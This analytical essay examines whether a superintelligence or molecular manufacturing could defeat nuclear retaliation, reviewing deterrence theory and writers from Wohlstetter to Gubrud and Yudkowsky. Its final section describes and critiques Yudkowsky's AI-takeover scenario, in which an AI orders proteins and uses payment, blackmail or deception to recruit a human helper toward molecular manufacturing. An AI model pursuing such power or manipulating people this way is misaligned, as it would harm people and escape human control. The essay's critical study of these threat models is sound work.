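# Superintelligence, New Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence: How Early Writers Argued and What Became of the Argument

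## Nuclear retaliation and the ways it could be defeated

Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear destruction in return. Since the early Cold War it has limited what strong states can do to rivals that have nuclear weapons. Some writers on artificial intelligence have held that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would remove that limit because it or its owner would invent weapons that nuclear arsenals could not protect against. Whether this premise, the novel-weapon assumption, is sound depends on how retaliation works and what it takes to stop it.

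### Second-strike capability

A threat to retaliate is unlikely to deter an enemy whose first strike could destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, against the common view that a few bombs on each side made war unthinkable. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive, because each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving so large an attack, even in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater.

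On this view, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1960, Wohlstetter argued that the force must be able to strike back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack, since it would be a mistake to count on the enemy planning badly.

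The enemy also has to know that the other side can retaliate. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) included both the capability and the opponent's understanding of it in its definition of deterrence. This is one reason the American defense secretary Robert McNamara publicly announced that his forces could survive a Soviet surprise attack and still destroy their targets.

States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and keeping many of them in different forms, as Keir Lieber and Daryl Press explain in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Each way of basing a weapon has its own weakness:

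- A silo shields a missile from anything but a very close hit, but it cannot move, and the enemy can find out where it is.
- A mobile launcher, essentially a large truck with a missile on it, survives by driving from one hiding place to another. It has little protection once someone finds it.
- A bomber can take off on warning and, unlike a missile, can turn back. It needs fuel, tankers and a way past air defenses.
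- A submarine is the hardest to find, because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Orders may have trouble reaching it for related reasons.

The United States keeps nuclear weapons in silos, on bombers and on submarines. Russia and China also have missiles on mobile road launchers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Countries keep several kinds of weapon so that a breakthrough against one kind leaves the others able to fire.

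Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this sort of deterrence limits how far one state can coerce another but does not end coercion. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries cannot make it give up what it cares about most. A threat to use nuclear weapons over lesser matters is hard to believe, which is why American warheads did not keep Russia out of Ukraine.

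### How retaliation can fail

Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy its targets despite shelters. Retaliation fails if any one of these is not met, so an attacker has several different ways to defeat it, and a new weapon might help with only some of them.

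**No order to retaliate.** An attacker can try to kill the leadership or cut its communications, which strategists call decapitation. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that this could be a single point of failure. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) To guard against decapitation, British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, to be opened if Britain seems to have been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if the national command appeared to be dead. If AI makes assassination by drone easy, Goldstein and Salib expect governments to make more arrangements of this kind, raising the risk of accidental launch.

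A leader might also survive an attack and decline to fire. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, gives the example of a known pacifist. A more ordinary case is a leader who has lost most of their missiles but not their cities, and who expects that firing the rest would provoke a worse attack.

One way to defeat retaliation is to destroy or disable the opponent's nuclear weapons first. Strategists call an attack on those weapons counterforce, and one meant to leave nothing to retaliate with is a disarming strike. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that better guidance had raised this to about 90 percent by 2017. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate an arsenal of 200 silos. Montoya and Kemp, in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, are more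 reassuring. They use published data on accuracy and hardness to conclude that American silos would work and American missiles would survive. The two findings concern different attackers, so both could be right.

A state that fears an attack on its missile silos can launch its missiles before the incoming warheads land. Montoya and Kemp estimate that this leaves an American president between zero and 20 minutes to decide. That is little time for a sound decision about whether to start a nuclear war based on a warning signal.

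Hidden weapons pose a different problem, since the attacker must find all of them at nearly the same moment. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Winter-Levy accepts that the navy was good at this but does not think it ever came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet deterrent. AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and intercepted messages. The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and loudspeakers that play recordings of submarines.

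Disabling weapons by cyberattack might at least give the attacker time. But the attacker cannot test the malicious code on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered test might look like the start of a war.

**Interception.** Missile defenses have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit missiles traveling at around 20 times the speed of sound. They must also tell warheads from decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy describes American discussion of a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop other weapons, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

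**Damage that the attacker can bear.** Wohlstetter thought the word "extinction" had not been analyzed enough. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Shelters could also make retaliation much less deadly. By his figures, five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but killing as many would take about 60 weapons if the city had shelters of moderate strength and over a thousand if it had deep rock shelters.

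How much damage an attacker could accept is still disputed. Under the classic theory of mutually assured destruction, an attacker gains nothing worth having once a tenth of a large arsenal gets through. American policy has long followed the opposing view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The disagreement is as much political as technical, and it determines whether a new weapon has to be perfect to matter.

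### An illustration with 200 weapons

Suppose a state has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker destroys each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13 percent, and on average two weapons are left. If the probability rises to 0.999, the chance of destroying all 200 rises to about 82 percent, so there is still nearly one chance in five that the state has at least one weapon to retaliate with. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.99995 for each weapon, or one failure in 20,000.

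These numbers are close to those in the debate over silos. If one warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, as Lieber and Press estimate, two independent warheads have a 99 percent chance and three have a 99.9 percent chance. Against 200 silos, the attacker would need 400 warheads for a 13 percent chance of destroying them all and 600 for an 82 percent chance.

Independence is a simplification, however, because real errors would tend to occur together. If the whole attack depended on one tracking system that worked perfectly 99 times in 100 and otherwise failed completely, each weapon would still face a 99 percent chance of destruction. But the chance that none survived would now also be 99 percent, and in the other 1 percent of cases all 200 would survive.

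The weapons are also not independent of each other. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one boat could mean missing as many warheads as the entire arsenal in the example. On land, the 450 American silos share 45 launch control centers, according to War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, although aircraft can also send the order to launch. The first explosions also warn whoever is left. The true chance of destroying every weapon could therefore be well above or well below 13 percent.

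An attacker would not know how likely a disarming strike was to succeed, because nobody can rehearse one. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, asks what a president would do on hearing that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might well doubt it, and if he ordered a strike and the AI was wrong, he would risk nuclear retaliation against his own cities.

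This doubt helps the defender. Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modeled how China's nuclear forces would have fared against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found their ability to retaliate far from assured. China seems to have regarded a modest chance of retaliation as enough to deter an attack. No country launched a nuclear attack on China, though this does not prove that its arsenal was the reason.

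### States and machines as attackers

So far the attacker has been a government with something to lose. Writers on superintelligence mix this case with another. In the first, a state uses a superintelligence it controls against its rivals. In the second, a superintelligence acts for itself, with goals that no government gave it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) already considers a state, an elite group or an individual with a decisive technological lead, as well as a machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it.

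A state with a superintelligence still has a capital, a population and leaders who want to stay alive, so it can be threatened with retaliation like any other state. It also already has satellites, armed forces and quite possibly thousands of warheads. To make a disarming strike look feasible, the AI might only need to improve the state's ability to find and track targets it already knows how to destroy.

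A superintelligence that acts for itself has no cities or population to threaten. pimpale makes a similar point about terrorists and dictators who care neither for their own lives nor for anyone else's. The AI would presumably still depend on data centers, power stations and factories, which nuclear weapons could destroy. But the defenders would have to know where it was running, and it might be running in their own country.

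An AI's attitude to risk might also differ from a state's. In the online discussion *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader thought the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world hegemony or destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. But such an AI would begin with no army or arsenal and would have to acquire physical power. The argument therefore depends more on the invention of new weapons when it is made about an AI than when it is made about a state.

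Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom usually calls it fast if it lasts minutes to days, medium if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or more, but later speakers often use "fast" for weeks or months. The speed matters because states that see a threat to their arsenals can fix the weakness if they have time.

Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other means a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can solve all major global coordination problems. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine.

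Molecular manufacturing, which remains hypothetical, means building products by positioning molecules under programmed control. In 2005, Bostrom named two breakthroughs that could produce a decisive lead, molecular manufacturing and AI.

None of these definitions explains how an attacker would stop a submarine from retaliating. pimpale argues that an actor has no decisive advantage over a nuclear power unless it can defeat at least one of the conditions retaliation depends on. A writer who claims such an advantage should therefore explain which condition fails, by what means, and for which kind of attacker. As late as 2025, Goldstein and Salib found that discussions of military AGI generally left out nuclear deterrence. Did the early writers show that new technology would defeat retaliation, or did they assume it?

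## Molecular manufacturing and nuclear stability in security writing, 1986 to 2008

Much of the early writing on how a new technology might defeat nuclear arsenals was about molecular manufacturing and treated AI as a side issue. This writing grew out of the work of K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the word nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) described a machine he called an assembler. Its stubby robot arm, about a hundred atoms long, would follow instructions on a molecular tape to add atoms to an object one or a few at a time. With energy, chemicals and the right tape, an assembler could build more assemblers.

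*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's estimate of how long a molecular machine would take to copy itself. He estimated that its parts, including several arms of about a million atoms each and a simple computer of about 100 million, would total less than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. The two machines would then make two more, and after ten hours there would be over 68 billion.

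Machines that multiply this fast could also produce weapons. *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book that Drexler wrote with two colleagues in 1991, includes a scenario about this in the chapter *Policy and Prospects*, in which large powers that are fairly close together race to develop molecular manufacturing. Japan leads, Europe follows and watches Japan with hostility, and the United States starts behind both but gains speed because of its resources and skill with software. All sides begin military research, some of it in secret.

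In 1995 Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. According to *Nano-tech*, an article on a Stanford University website, he said that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power. He also feared that badly informed officials would restrict the technology, and that the restrictions would hold back useful commercial work and give an irrevocable advantage to anyone who ignored them. Jeremiah's former post gives the remark some weight, but in the passages that later writers quote, he does not explain how the change would come about or what would happen to existing nuclear forces.

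Analysts at the research organization RAND were more cautious in the same year. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) reported that scientists and policymakers disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing could become viable in the foreseeable future. They offered no road map because they thought the field too immature for a credible one, but they recommended a careful feasibility study, partly to protect the United States from technological surprise by foreign countries.

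### Gubrud's ways around a nuclear arsenal

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the most detailed treatment of nuclear deterrence in this literature. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) criticized American military planners for imagining future wars in which only their own side had advanced weapons. He thought the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged this, although Iraq was a generation behind in technology and had no allies to call on. He wrote that people who fantasize about future weapons commonly make the mistake of assuming that the weapons will work perfectly and that the enemy will neither take simple precautions nor catch up.

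Gubrud nonetheless thought that molecular manufacturing could eventually undermine nuclear deterrence. He described four ways this might happen, each affecting a different requirement for retaliation.

The first is to make retaliation less deadly. Machines built by assemblers would dig deep tunnels, perhaps after tiny devices had cut fissures in the rock to save energy. Other devices would help absorb the shock of an explosion, and sealed life-support systems would keep out contaminated air. Because the digging machinery could be mass-produced, a government could shelter its whole population and spread the shelters out so that they offered no obvious targets. Gubrud guessed that construction might take days, and that a suitable transport system could empty the cities in a few hours. Wohlstetter's figures for deep rock shelters suggest how much difference this could make. However, a nuclear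 power that started digging would alarm its rivals by seeming to prepare for war. Gubrud suggested that a country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel free to build shelters first and that the nuclear powers might then copy it.

Mass-produced interceptors would offer another kind of protection. Gubrud accepted the usual objection that a missile defense has to be nearly perfect, because a single warhead that gets through can do unacceptable damage. An attacker can also set its warheads to explode when an interceptor hits them, opening a gap in the defense for the warheads that follow. He answered that replicating assemblers could produce small, capable interceptors in almost any number, but he claimed only that they would destroy a significant share of the missiles in a limited attack.

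An attacker could also disable the weapons before anyone fired them. Gubrud imagined spying and sabotage devices as small as tiny insects, which a state would secretly send into a rival's territory in peacetime. They might swarm over the weapons at a set time or quietly disable them at critical points. A government that discovered them would have trouble telling espionage, which states usually tolerate, from the start of an attack. It might have no further warning before it lost its weapons for good.

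Finally, Gubrud argued that nothing as large as an American Trident missile submarine could hide in waters that a rival could fill with miniature sensors. He said this would be true only once the arms buildup had reached saturation, so a country that had only just learned to make assemblers would not yet have this ability. Writers in the 2020s make a similar argument about detecting submarines with drones and AI-assisted sonar.

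Gubrud did not estimate how reliable any of these methods would be. As in the earlier illustration, even very reliable sabotage could easily miss a weapon or two in a large arsenal. Interceptors and shelters could reduce the harm from those weapons, and Gubrud expected an advanced power to combine the methods. He concluded that such a power could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 with impunity.

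### Why he doubted that anyone would get the chance

Gubrud added that these scenarios assume one country has gained a large advantage while its rival has stood still. He did not find this plausible.

His reasoning depended partly on the cost of developing molecular manufacturing, which he expected to fall steeply over time. The United States, for example, would have to spend a great deal to develop it a few years before its closest rivals, and countries that could not afford a crash program might still not be far behind. He thought a race would begin once the technology seemed achievable with about five years of effort, and that Russia, China, India and Israel would join it, as would the United States, Japan and Europe. Any winner would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented competitors from rising.

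Gubrud thought a potential attacker would probably hesitate, because nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology had become very refined. Even then, he doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large arsenal. He thought democratic leaders would probably recoil from an unprovoked war against a large country even if it had already lost its nuclear weapons.

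Countries that were behind could use the time to make their arsenals harder to defeat, by hiding weapons better, building more of them and developing new ways to get through defenses. Gubrud estimated that the world had manufactured about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945 and that the superpowers could have made several times as many without burdening their economies intolerably. He thought that with conventional technology alone, China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in a decade or so, and the United States could reach hundreds of thousands. With molecular manufacturing, the numbers might run into the millions.

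This reply depends on timing. By Gubrud's own figures, a country might need ten years to expand its arsenal but have only about five years' notice that molecular manufacturing was coming. A rival that had the technology might build shelters in days. A country might be able to arrange better hiding places faster than it could build more warheads, but if it waited for proof of the breakthrough, it could be too late to do either.

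Gubrud thought radiation would also help the defender, because he expected nanosystems to be especially vulnerable to it. Engineers could make them more tolerant, he thought, only with a substantial loss of performance. States might therefore build radiological weapons designed to contaminate whole regions badly enough to disable even hardened nanosystems. These weapons would also kill living things. He feared this would produce a new balance of terror, with far larger arsenals than in the Cold War and perhaps no more stability.

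### Instability between equals

Gubrud worried most about a confrontation between countries with roughly equal technology. He used two ideas from Cold War strategy. The first is that an arms race is unstable if getting slightly ahead brings a large advantage, because then nobody can risk waiting. The second is that a crisis is unstable if striking first brings a large advantage, because then each side has a reason to attack before the other does.

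Gubrud thought self-replicating production would make the arms race unstable. If one side began to multiply its factories, its rival would fall behind by another factor of two with each generation of replicators it missed. Even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so a government that saw a rival start would be under great pressure to start as well.

Gubrud expected crises to be unstable because both sides would fill the oceans and the space near Earth, which no country owns, with small machines, and the two forces would be mixed together. An attacker could order all of its machines to strike at the same instant. The victim could try to warn the rest of its force, but a warning travels no faster than light, about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, and any processing would delay it further. A machine with an enemy very close by might be destroyed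 before the warning arrived. The more machines there were, the closer together they would be, and the greater the advantage of attacking first.

Gubrud doubted that the enormous number of nuclear weapons such countries could build would deter them from starting a war when commanders had so little time, though in principle it should. A commander might also think that a war could be limited to the sea and space, away from cities. Gubrud's precedent was the period between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when long-range missiles cut warning times to minutes and the two superpowers came within a few accidents or bad decisions of nuclear war.

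When Gubrud wrote in his conclusion that deterrence would become obsolete, he was referring to this sort of confrontation. He meant that states with nanotechnology could not maintain a stable armed peace. This is compatible with his view that no single state was likely to win easily, since both sides might lose. He recommended a ban on space weapons, inspections to show that nobody was preparing a large buildup, and eventually a single international security system. He also wanted nuclear disarmament to continue, although he had argued that nuclear weapons might have a stabilizing effect.

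### The arithmetic of replication

How much of this follows depends on how long a system takes to copy itself. Thirty doublings would turn one kilogram of replicating machinery into about 1.07 billion kilograms, or roughly a million metric tons, the mass of about ten large aircraft carriers. Gubrud suggested a doubling time of perhaps as little as 15 minutes, at which rate thirty doublings would take seven and a half hours.

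Other writers gave quite different figures. Freitas and Merkle also describe a desktop factory that Drexler designed in 1992, with a mass of about one kilogram, which could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own components. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, thought a system would still be very worthwhile if it took 10,000 seconds to make its own mass in products, about as long as an inkjet printer takes to print its weight in ink. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Mike Treder (2005), a co-founder of the center, imagined slower, portable machines that produced their own weight in goods every day. The table assumes in each case that the product is more machinery of the same kind.

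| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for thirty doublings | Delay that leaves a rival 16 to 1 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Gubrud | 7.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 seconds | Drexler's assembler, in Freitas and Merkle | 8.3 hours | 67 minutes |
| 1 hour | Drexler's desktop factory, in Freitas and Merkle | 30 hours | 4 hours |
| 10,000 seconds | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 83 hours | 11 hours |
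| 1 day | Treder | 30 days | 4 days |

The last column is based on four missed generations, which leave a rival behind by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If a generation takes 15 minutes, a government that needs an hour to confirm what is happening and give an order falls that far behind before it acts. If a generation takes 10,000 seconds, the same hour puts it behind by a factor of only about 1.3. Governments could perhaps manage an arms race at the slower rates, but at the fastest rates they would probably have to let machines decide.

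The last of the thirty doublings adds more than 500,000 metric tons, and doing that in 15 minutes means supplying and processing about 600 metric tons of material every second. Gubrud recognized that the available matter and energy would limit growth, and that early systems would be slower and need special conditions such as vats of fluid. He allowed as little as a day for a complete buildup, because the first machines would have to make other machines, which would then make the weapons.

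The limit also affects how long a lead lasts. Suppose that two equal countries can each support a million metric tons of machinery, and that one starts an hour after the other. At Gubrud's rate, the leader reaches its limit after seven and a half hours, when its rival has about 67,000 metric tons. An hour later the two are level. The leader would therefore have only a brief period in which to attack or to seize resources that both sides could use. This would give it a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis, because a lead it did not use would provide little basis for lasting domination.

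### Gubrud on artificial intelligence

Gubrud thought AI could lead to essentially the same dilemmas even if assemblers proved unworkable. He used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", then very new, for systems that could rival or surpass the human brain and do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need people.

Gubrud's argument was mostly about labor. During the Cold War, people had limited the scale of production and the pace of weapons development because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Machines that could do every job would remove that limit. A fully automated industry could also, by definition, build more of itself, although Gubrud expected ordinary factories to do this much more slowly than molecular ones. Automated factories could produce familiar weapons in far larger numbers, so this part of the argument does not depend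 on AI inventing anything.

The combination of AI and assemblers worried him most. Human-level AI could enormously speed up the design of nanosystems, and assemblers could build much more powerful computers. He thought the order in which the two arrived might matter. If assemblers came early, the world would have some time to get used to self-replicating machinery, whereas if they came after advanced AI, the step from breakthrough to full deployment would more likely be too fast to control.

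Gubrud also knew the argument that AI systems might improve themselves until people could no longer understand or control them. This frightened him, but he was more frightened that rival states might commit such machines to war against each other, and that humanity could die in the crossfire. His fear involved several systems, whereas later writers on superintelligence often started from a single system with no equal.

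### From nuclear balance to arms control

Treder's essay is less technical than Gubrud's. He thought the world had avoided a third world war because of mutually assured destruction and because countries depended on each other for trade, and he argued that molecular manufacturing threatened both. A country that could make whatever it needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with its neighbors. It could also design, test and stockpile large numbers of weapons cheaply.

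Treder gave several reasons why countries armed in this way would not settle into a balance like that of the Cold War. Nuclear weapons take a large industrial effort that other countries can watch for, but an arms program based on small, general-purpose machines would be much harder to track. Rapid prototyping would shorten development, and once a design was ready, a country could make vast numbers of weapons overnight. (At one doubling a day, the country would need many factories to begin with.) More countries would probably have the technology than have nuclear weapons. Treder admitted that uncertainty about a rival's strength might make governments careful, but said it might also tempt them to attack first. He expected a "perilously unstable new arms race" and said coups, civil wars and terrorism by groups with their own factories were also possible.

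These are reasons to think that a balance based on the new weapons would be fragile, but they do not show that the new weapons would defeat nuclear weapons. Treder wrote that the world could no longer rely on mutually assured destruction, but he did not explain what would stop a submarine from firing its missiles. His colleague Chris Phoenix wrote separately about the military implications of molecular manufacturing for the website Nanotechnology Now.

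Thomas Vandermolen, an intelligence officer in the U.S. Navy, introduced military readers to the center's ideas. In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, Vandermolen (2006) warned that states could build up large forces in weeks or months and that arms races might break out regularly around the world. He also expected that small groups and individuals would gain access to weapons of mass destruction and that cheap sensors would put whole populations under surveillance. In a note, he acknowledged that an arms race might stabilize some situations if both sides had matching stocks of conventional weapons, but he thought it naive to depend on this.

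Vandermolen wrote that a state with molecular manufacturing could promptly and easily overwhelm any enemy without it. This might well be right if the enemy had no nuclear weapons, but he did not say whether it would also be true of an enemy that had them. Nuclear weapons appear in his article mainly as a comparison. He likened leaving molecular manufacturing unregulated to giving every country nuclear reactors and assuming that none would use them to make bombs. He also pointed out that molecular manufacturing would need no exotic materials that inspectors could detect from a distance, and that nuclear weapons cannot make copies of themselves.

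He thought the technology could be ten years away or fifty. He also thought a purely American program might fall behind competitors that drew on scientists from around the world, so he preferred an international body to a regime that the United States imposed. He rejected a research ban because nobody could verify it and because poor countries would want the technology for clean water, housing and power.

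Vandermolen sympathized with the center's plan. Under it, a closely guarded crash program would build the first nanofactory, a self-contained machine for molecular manufacturing, before any competing project succeeded. Its owners would then distribute copies around the world, starting with the poorest regions. Each copy would be built to block the manufacture of certain products and to destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. The plan was meant to prevent an arms race, but it would work only if one project developed the technology first and could keep others from building unrestricted versions. Gubrud had thought such a lead was unlikely and would last a few years at most.

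Some writers on arms control were concerned with nearer-term possibilities. *From The Lab To The Battlefield?*, a paper replying to a call for an "Inner Space Treaty" on nanotechnology, pointed out that nanotechnology could refine existing nuclear weapon designs. On that view, nanotechnology might make nuclear weapons more dangerous and leave them as important as before.

### Designs without devices

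Gubrud wrote in 1997 that no one was close to building an assembler, and Vandermolen acknowledged in 2006 that there was still no working molecular fabricator. Some prominent chemists thought Drexler's machines were impossible. With no working assembler to measure, writers based their figures for copying times on assumptions about how many atoms a machine would contain and how fast its arms could move.

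The engineering designs behind these figures were also incomplete. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, criticized earlier proposals, including Drexler's designs of 1986 and 1992, for giving too little detail to estimate how difficult or useful the systems would be. It described an architecture in enough detail for readers to estimate a factory's mass, volume and power requirements. This was useful, but the factory did not exist, and a country planning its defenses could not have learned from the paper whether the relevant doubling time was 15 minutes or several days, or whether the machines would work at all.

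In a later edition of his book, Drexler complained that readers had misunderstood his replicating assemblers, and that the reaction had made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. By the time Vandermolen wrote, proponents had mostly come to favor small fabricators fixed inside a factory, which could build more fabricators only with extensive outside help. They considered this simpler, more efficient and safer than releasing microscopic self-copying robots.

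The change might matter for deterrence as well as for safety. A factory needs power and materials, and an enemy that knows where it is can attack it. As long as production depended on factories, a rival with surviving nuclear weapons could threaten the buildup itself, at least until the factories were very numerous or well hidden.

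## From designs to physical power: the argument in AI writing, 2001 to 2013

Gubrud, Treder and Vandermolen asked what governments would do with molecular manufacturing. Writers on AI had to explain how a program running on a computer could threaten anyone in the physical world, and molecular manufacturing became one of their main answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known version of the argument. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was about designing an AI with benevolent goals, which he called a Friendly AI. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" circulated as a draft in 2006 and appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). When he announced an early draft of the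 chapter, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the older work.

### Which technology should come first

The 2008 book has a separate chapter on the dangers of nanotechnology, by Phoenix and Treder. Yudkowsky was more interested in how molecular manufacturing and AI would affect each other. He imagined an international consortium that develops molecular manufacturing and handles the obvious dangers well. It prevents accidental releases of replicating machines, sets up defenses against malicious ones and restricts access to the most powerful equipment. But extremely powerful computers would be among the first products and would seem safe to distribute. Someone could then use brute computing power to build an AI without understanding how it worked, and that AI might destroy humanity.

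For this reason Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to come before molecular manufacturing. He thought a Friendly AI would help people deal with molecular manufacturing, but he could not see how molecular manufacturing would make it easier to build a Friendly AI. Gubrud had seen an advantage in the opposite order, but he worried mainly about war between states, while Yudkowsky most feared a single AI with the wrong goals.

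### A week to molecular machines

Yudkowsky's argument about physical power begins with the speed of thought. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibers carry signals at 150 meters per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for an operation. Yudkowsky concluded that a brain could in principle work a million times as fast as a human one, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds, without being smaller or colder.

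Yudkowsky used an analogy to answer the objection that an AI would still have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. He imagined a human civilization locked in a box and able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimeter per second. Its people would have ages to plan each movement, and they would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. Molecular manufacturing would be attractive because molecules react extremely quickly. Drexler had analyzed molecular manipulators that would perform over a million operations per second.

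The chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic describes one possible route. The AI first solves the protein folding problem well enough to design molecules that fold into useful shapes. It orders them from commercial laboratories and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to receive and combine them. This produces a crude molecular machine that can take instructions from outside. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and continues until it has molecular manufacturing.

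Yudkowsky thought this could "imaginably" take about a week from the moment the AI became able to solve protein folding. At a millionfold speedup, the AI would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that week.

He acknowledged that this was speculative. He had thought of the route himself, and he expected an AI with thousands of years to consider the problem would find a better one. He also warned that each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, even though people often find detailed stories more believable. The AI needed "rapid infrastructure", his term for a way to act on the world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular manufacturing was his main example, but he said there might be others.

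### The premises of the argument

Yudkowsky did not write the argument as a list, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The AI thinks much faster than people do.
2. The main obstacle to molecular manufacturing is design, which fast thinking can overcome.
3. A small physical foothold, such as some deliveries and one helper, is enough to start.
4. Replication then supplies machinery on whatever scale the AI needs.

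The physics supports the first premise only as a possibility. It does not show that the first AI with human-level ability would run anywhere near a million times as fast as a person. However, the argument could still hold with a much smaller speedup. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would do about 19 years' worth of human thinking in a week.

The second premise is more doubtful. Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories boasted of filling orders in 72 hours. That allows about two rounds of orders in a week, so the AI's designs would have to work almost the first time. If it needed 50 rounds of trial and error, waiting for deliveries would take 150 days no matter how fast it could think. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI with 8,000 years to think between orders would make few mistakes, but that depends on how well it could predict chemistry from what people already knew. Even the accurate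 prediction of protein structures since 2020 covers only part of that problem.

The third premise looks easier to accept, since people often do paid errands for strangers without asking many questions. But it depends on the second, because an AI that needed hundreds of experiments would probably need a laboratory with trained staff, which would be more expensive and harder to keep secret.

The fourth premise comes from the older writing on assemblers and is no better supported here than it was there.

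Yudkowsky answered doubts about particular steps by arguing that an AI blocked on one path would choose another. In a hypothetical case where a route has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole route has about a 33 percent chance. With five such routes that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 86 percent. But if all five rely on a kind of machine that cannot exist, they all fail. The argument is therefore least convincing where every route depends on the same untested idea, as many of the scenarios depended on molecular manufacturing.

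### Armed opponents

The four premises don't mention opponents, who appear only in the conclusion. There, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with molecular manufacturing could potentially "rewrite the solar system unopposed." He thought it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. He expected events to move at the AI's speed, so that people would have lost before they finished thinking that they should do something.

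He advised programmers not to rely on threatening an AI with superior military force, because, he wrote, the only dependable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. For the same reason, he called absolute power a "conservative engineering assumption." An AI that would stay friendly with unlimited power should also be friendly with less, just as a bridge that can carry trucks can carry cars.

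This is sensible advice for a designer, but it is not evidence that an AI could defeat a nuclear power. An engineer can design a bridge to hold a 40-ton truck without predicting that one will cross it. Yudkowsky also believed that sudden, large jumps in intelligence were likely, so his scenario was more than a safety margin. But his reasons for expecting them were not reasons to expect nuclear retaliation to fail.

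He was aware of nuclear deterrence. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he observed that no shield could deflect a nuclear explosion and that countries relied instead on "a balance of offensive terror." He was explaining why he doubted that defenses against nanotechnology would arrive before the weapons did, and he did not apply the point to a hostile AI. If offense is usually easier than defense, the AI would also have trouble protecting its computers and factories from nuclear weapons.

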